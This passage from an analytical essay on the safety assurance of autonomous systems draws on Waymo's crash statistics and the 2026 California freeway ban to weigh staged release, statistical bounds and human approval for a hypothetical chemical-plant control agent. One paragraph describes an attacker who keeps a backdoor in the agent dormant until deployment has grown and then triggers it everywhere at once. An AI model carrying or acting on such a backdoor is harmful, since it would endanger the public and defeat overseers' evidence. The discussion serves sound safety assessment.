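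The evidence about deaths alone is much weaker. At the national human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would therefore be just too short to show, at 95% confidence, that the cars match human drivers. A single death would raise the distance required to about 435 million miles. The national rate also includes freeways and rural roads, so it is not the right benchmark for city streets. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

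Waymo also cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the result relies on the simulator and covers only crashes that human drivers had already had, so it cannot reveal new kinds of fatal mistake.

The mileage also combines several software versions. Waymo uses a separate safety case, not this mileage, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. The mileage then provides a check on whether the release process has worked so far.

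### A danger that the average can hide

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three of the cars entered a section of freeway closed for construction on 5 November. The next day, a video showed another trying to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It also restricted freeway driving in its other markets but continued to operate on surface streets.

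The ban is consistent with the injury statistics. The published comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, and a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything does not count as an injury crash.

Even a comparison that included freeways could fail to reveal the danger. Suppose that one mile in 100,000 passes through a closed construction zone, and that the cars have an injury crash every 10,000 miles there, more than 25 times the average human crash rate. The 271.3 million miles would include only about 2,700 miles in construction zones, which would add 0.27 expected crashes to a total of about 180.

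The department treated the incidents as near misses in a recognisable situation. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that similar events on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrective actions. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because they might enter closed freeway construction zones. The repeated incidents were evidence that the repair had not fully worked, and the department could act on that evidence without waiting for an injury.

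Besides counting failures, an assessor of the plant should likewise look for rare conditions in which the agent repeatedly comes close to failing. This works only for conditions that appear in the record, a limit Schwarzer and Niekum also found in forecasts from near misses.

### Extending the release in stages

In a staged release, a system starts small, and each period without failure justifies a limited extension. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes Waymo's approach as a sequence of closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads. Salako and Muhammad describe a formal version for driverless vehicles, called confidence bootstrapping, in which a conservative statistical bound for a limited future period determines each extension.

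The plant's owner could use a result that Bloomfield and Rushby rely on. If there was already good reason before the trials to believe that the system has no faults, n clean trials can support a prediction of about 10n more clean ones.

| Stage | Columns | Commands in one year | Clean commands needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 35 | 3.7 million | 370,000, in simulation |
| Year 2 | 350 | 37 million | 3.7 million |
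| Year 3 | 3,500 | 370 million | 37 million |

Suppose the engineers are 95% sure that no fault could cause a catastrophe. In the remaining 5%, the failure rate could be anything. Let u be the chance that a faulty system would have produced n clean results. The probability of a failure in the next 10n commands is then at most

0.05u(1 − u¹⁰) / (0.95 + 0.05u).

The worst case is a fault with u of about 0.79, which is rare enough that it will probably go undetected in the test but common enough that it will probably cause a failure in the next stage. In this case, the formula gives a 3.6% probability of a failure in that stage. Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer, who lacks the prior confidence, would put it at 91%.

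Zhao and colleagues suggest getting some of this prior confidence from separate safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, since engineers can verify these with conventional methods. The plant's trip is one such subsystem.

A clean record also becomes less relevant when the system or its surroundings change. Chambers argues that changing a single line of code, or one parameter in a neural network, invalidates any claim based on past operating hours. This is too strict only if engineers can show that the change doesn't make the system less safe.

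*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much of an earlier record carries over to a new setting. In its example, an assessor starts with 80% confidence in a driverless vehicle. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, confidence rises to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it to 89.9%. More experience in the old setting cannot raise it further, because the assessor's prior confidence and assumptions about how the two settings compare determine the limit.

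Early users also bear more risk than later ones because there is the least evidence at the start. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this acceptable if the initial risk is already tolerable. They also see value in continuing to look for failures, since investigating and repairing minor faults can prevent major ones. This worked fairly well in Waymo's freeway expansion. The cars made mistakes, but nobody was hurt in the construction zones, and the company and regulator pulled back.

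Staged release works poorly when even the first failure is intolerable. In the plant, the formula limits the risk in a single stage, but the risk adds up across stages. If the engineers initially believed there was a 5% chance that the system had a catastrophic fault, the total chance of a catastrophe over its life could be nearly 5%. The thousand-year target allows only about 1% in ten years. Starting with 35 columns limits the damage from an accident that affects one column, but it does not help if a single failure could poison a city.

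It also works poorly against an attacker who can wait. Someone with a backdoor into the agent could leave it unused while the owner expands from 35 columns to 3,500, then trigger it everywhere at once. The clean years would provide no evidence about this danger, because the attacker would have produced them by waiting. The calculation assumes that a fault is equally likely to appear at every stage, but an attacker can trigger it at the stage where it does the most harm.

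### When no argument is strong enough

If the owner cannot justify the claim that dangerous pressure commands are rare enough, a person could continue to approve each command that changes the pressure. If these are 1% of accepted commands, the fleet produces 10,000 a day. Reviewing them at one minute each would occupy 21 engineers working eight-hour shifts. Like the trip, the engineers should rely on a separate gauge.

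The owner could also narrow the task, for example by letting the agent adjust the pressure only during steady operation, not during start-up. Keeping a smaller amount of toxic material on site would reduce the harm from a leak, whatever its cause. If none of these measures makes the remaining risk acceptable, the owner should not deploy the agent.

Refusing approval can also lead to deaths. Kalra and Paddock warn that a test that fails to show that a technology is better prolongs the harm people cause, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013. Waymo cites another RAND study, which used modelling to find that releasing driverless cars when they are slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Human operators of chemical plants make mistakes too, so rejecting an agent because it is imperfect could leave a more dangerous system in place.

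This is a good argument when there is evidence that the new system causes less of the same harm, and when the harm comes in separate accidents, which lets people stop and correct the system. Waymo's injury record on surface streets meets both conditions. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there is no record to compare, and fewer ordinary accidents may not make up for it.

For example, suppose automating the plant's fleet would prevent ten deaths a year, but the worst accident would kill 10,000 people. Automation saves lives on average only if it raises the annual probability of that accident by less than one in 1,000. At 365 million commands a year, that limit is 2.7 × 10⁻¹² per command, the same as the thousand-year target. If the safety argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the accident would then have a 10% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is 50 lives a year,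 five times the number saved.

Strigini points out that early release also transfers risk between present and future users. The people at risk from an accident may not be those who benefit from automation, and an average over both groups does not show whether this is fair.

If only pressure commands need approval, the other 99% of accepted commands can still take effect automatically, so the owner keeps some of the benefits of automation. Approving the pressure commands takes the work of 21 engineers, and some benefit may be lost while commands wait for them.
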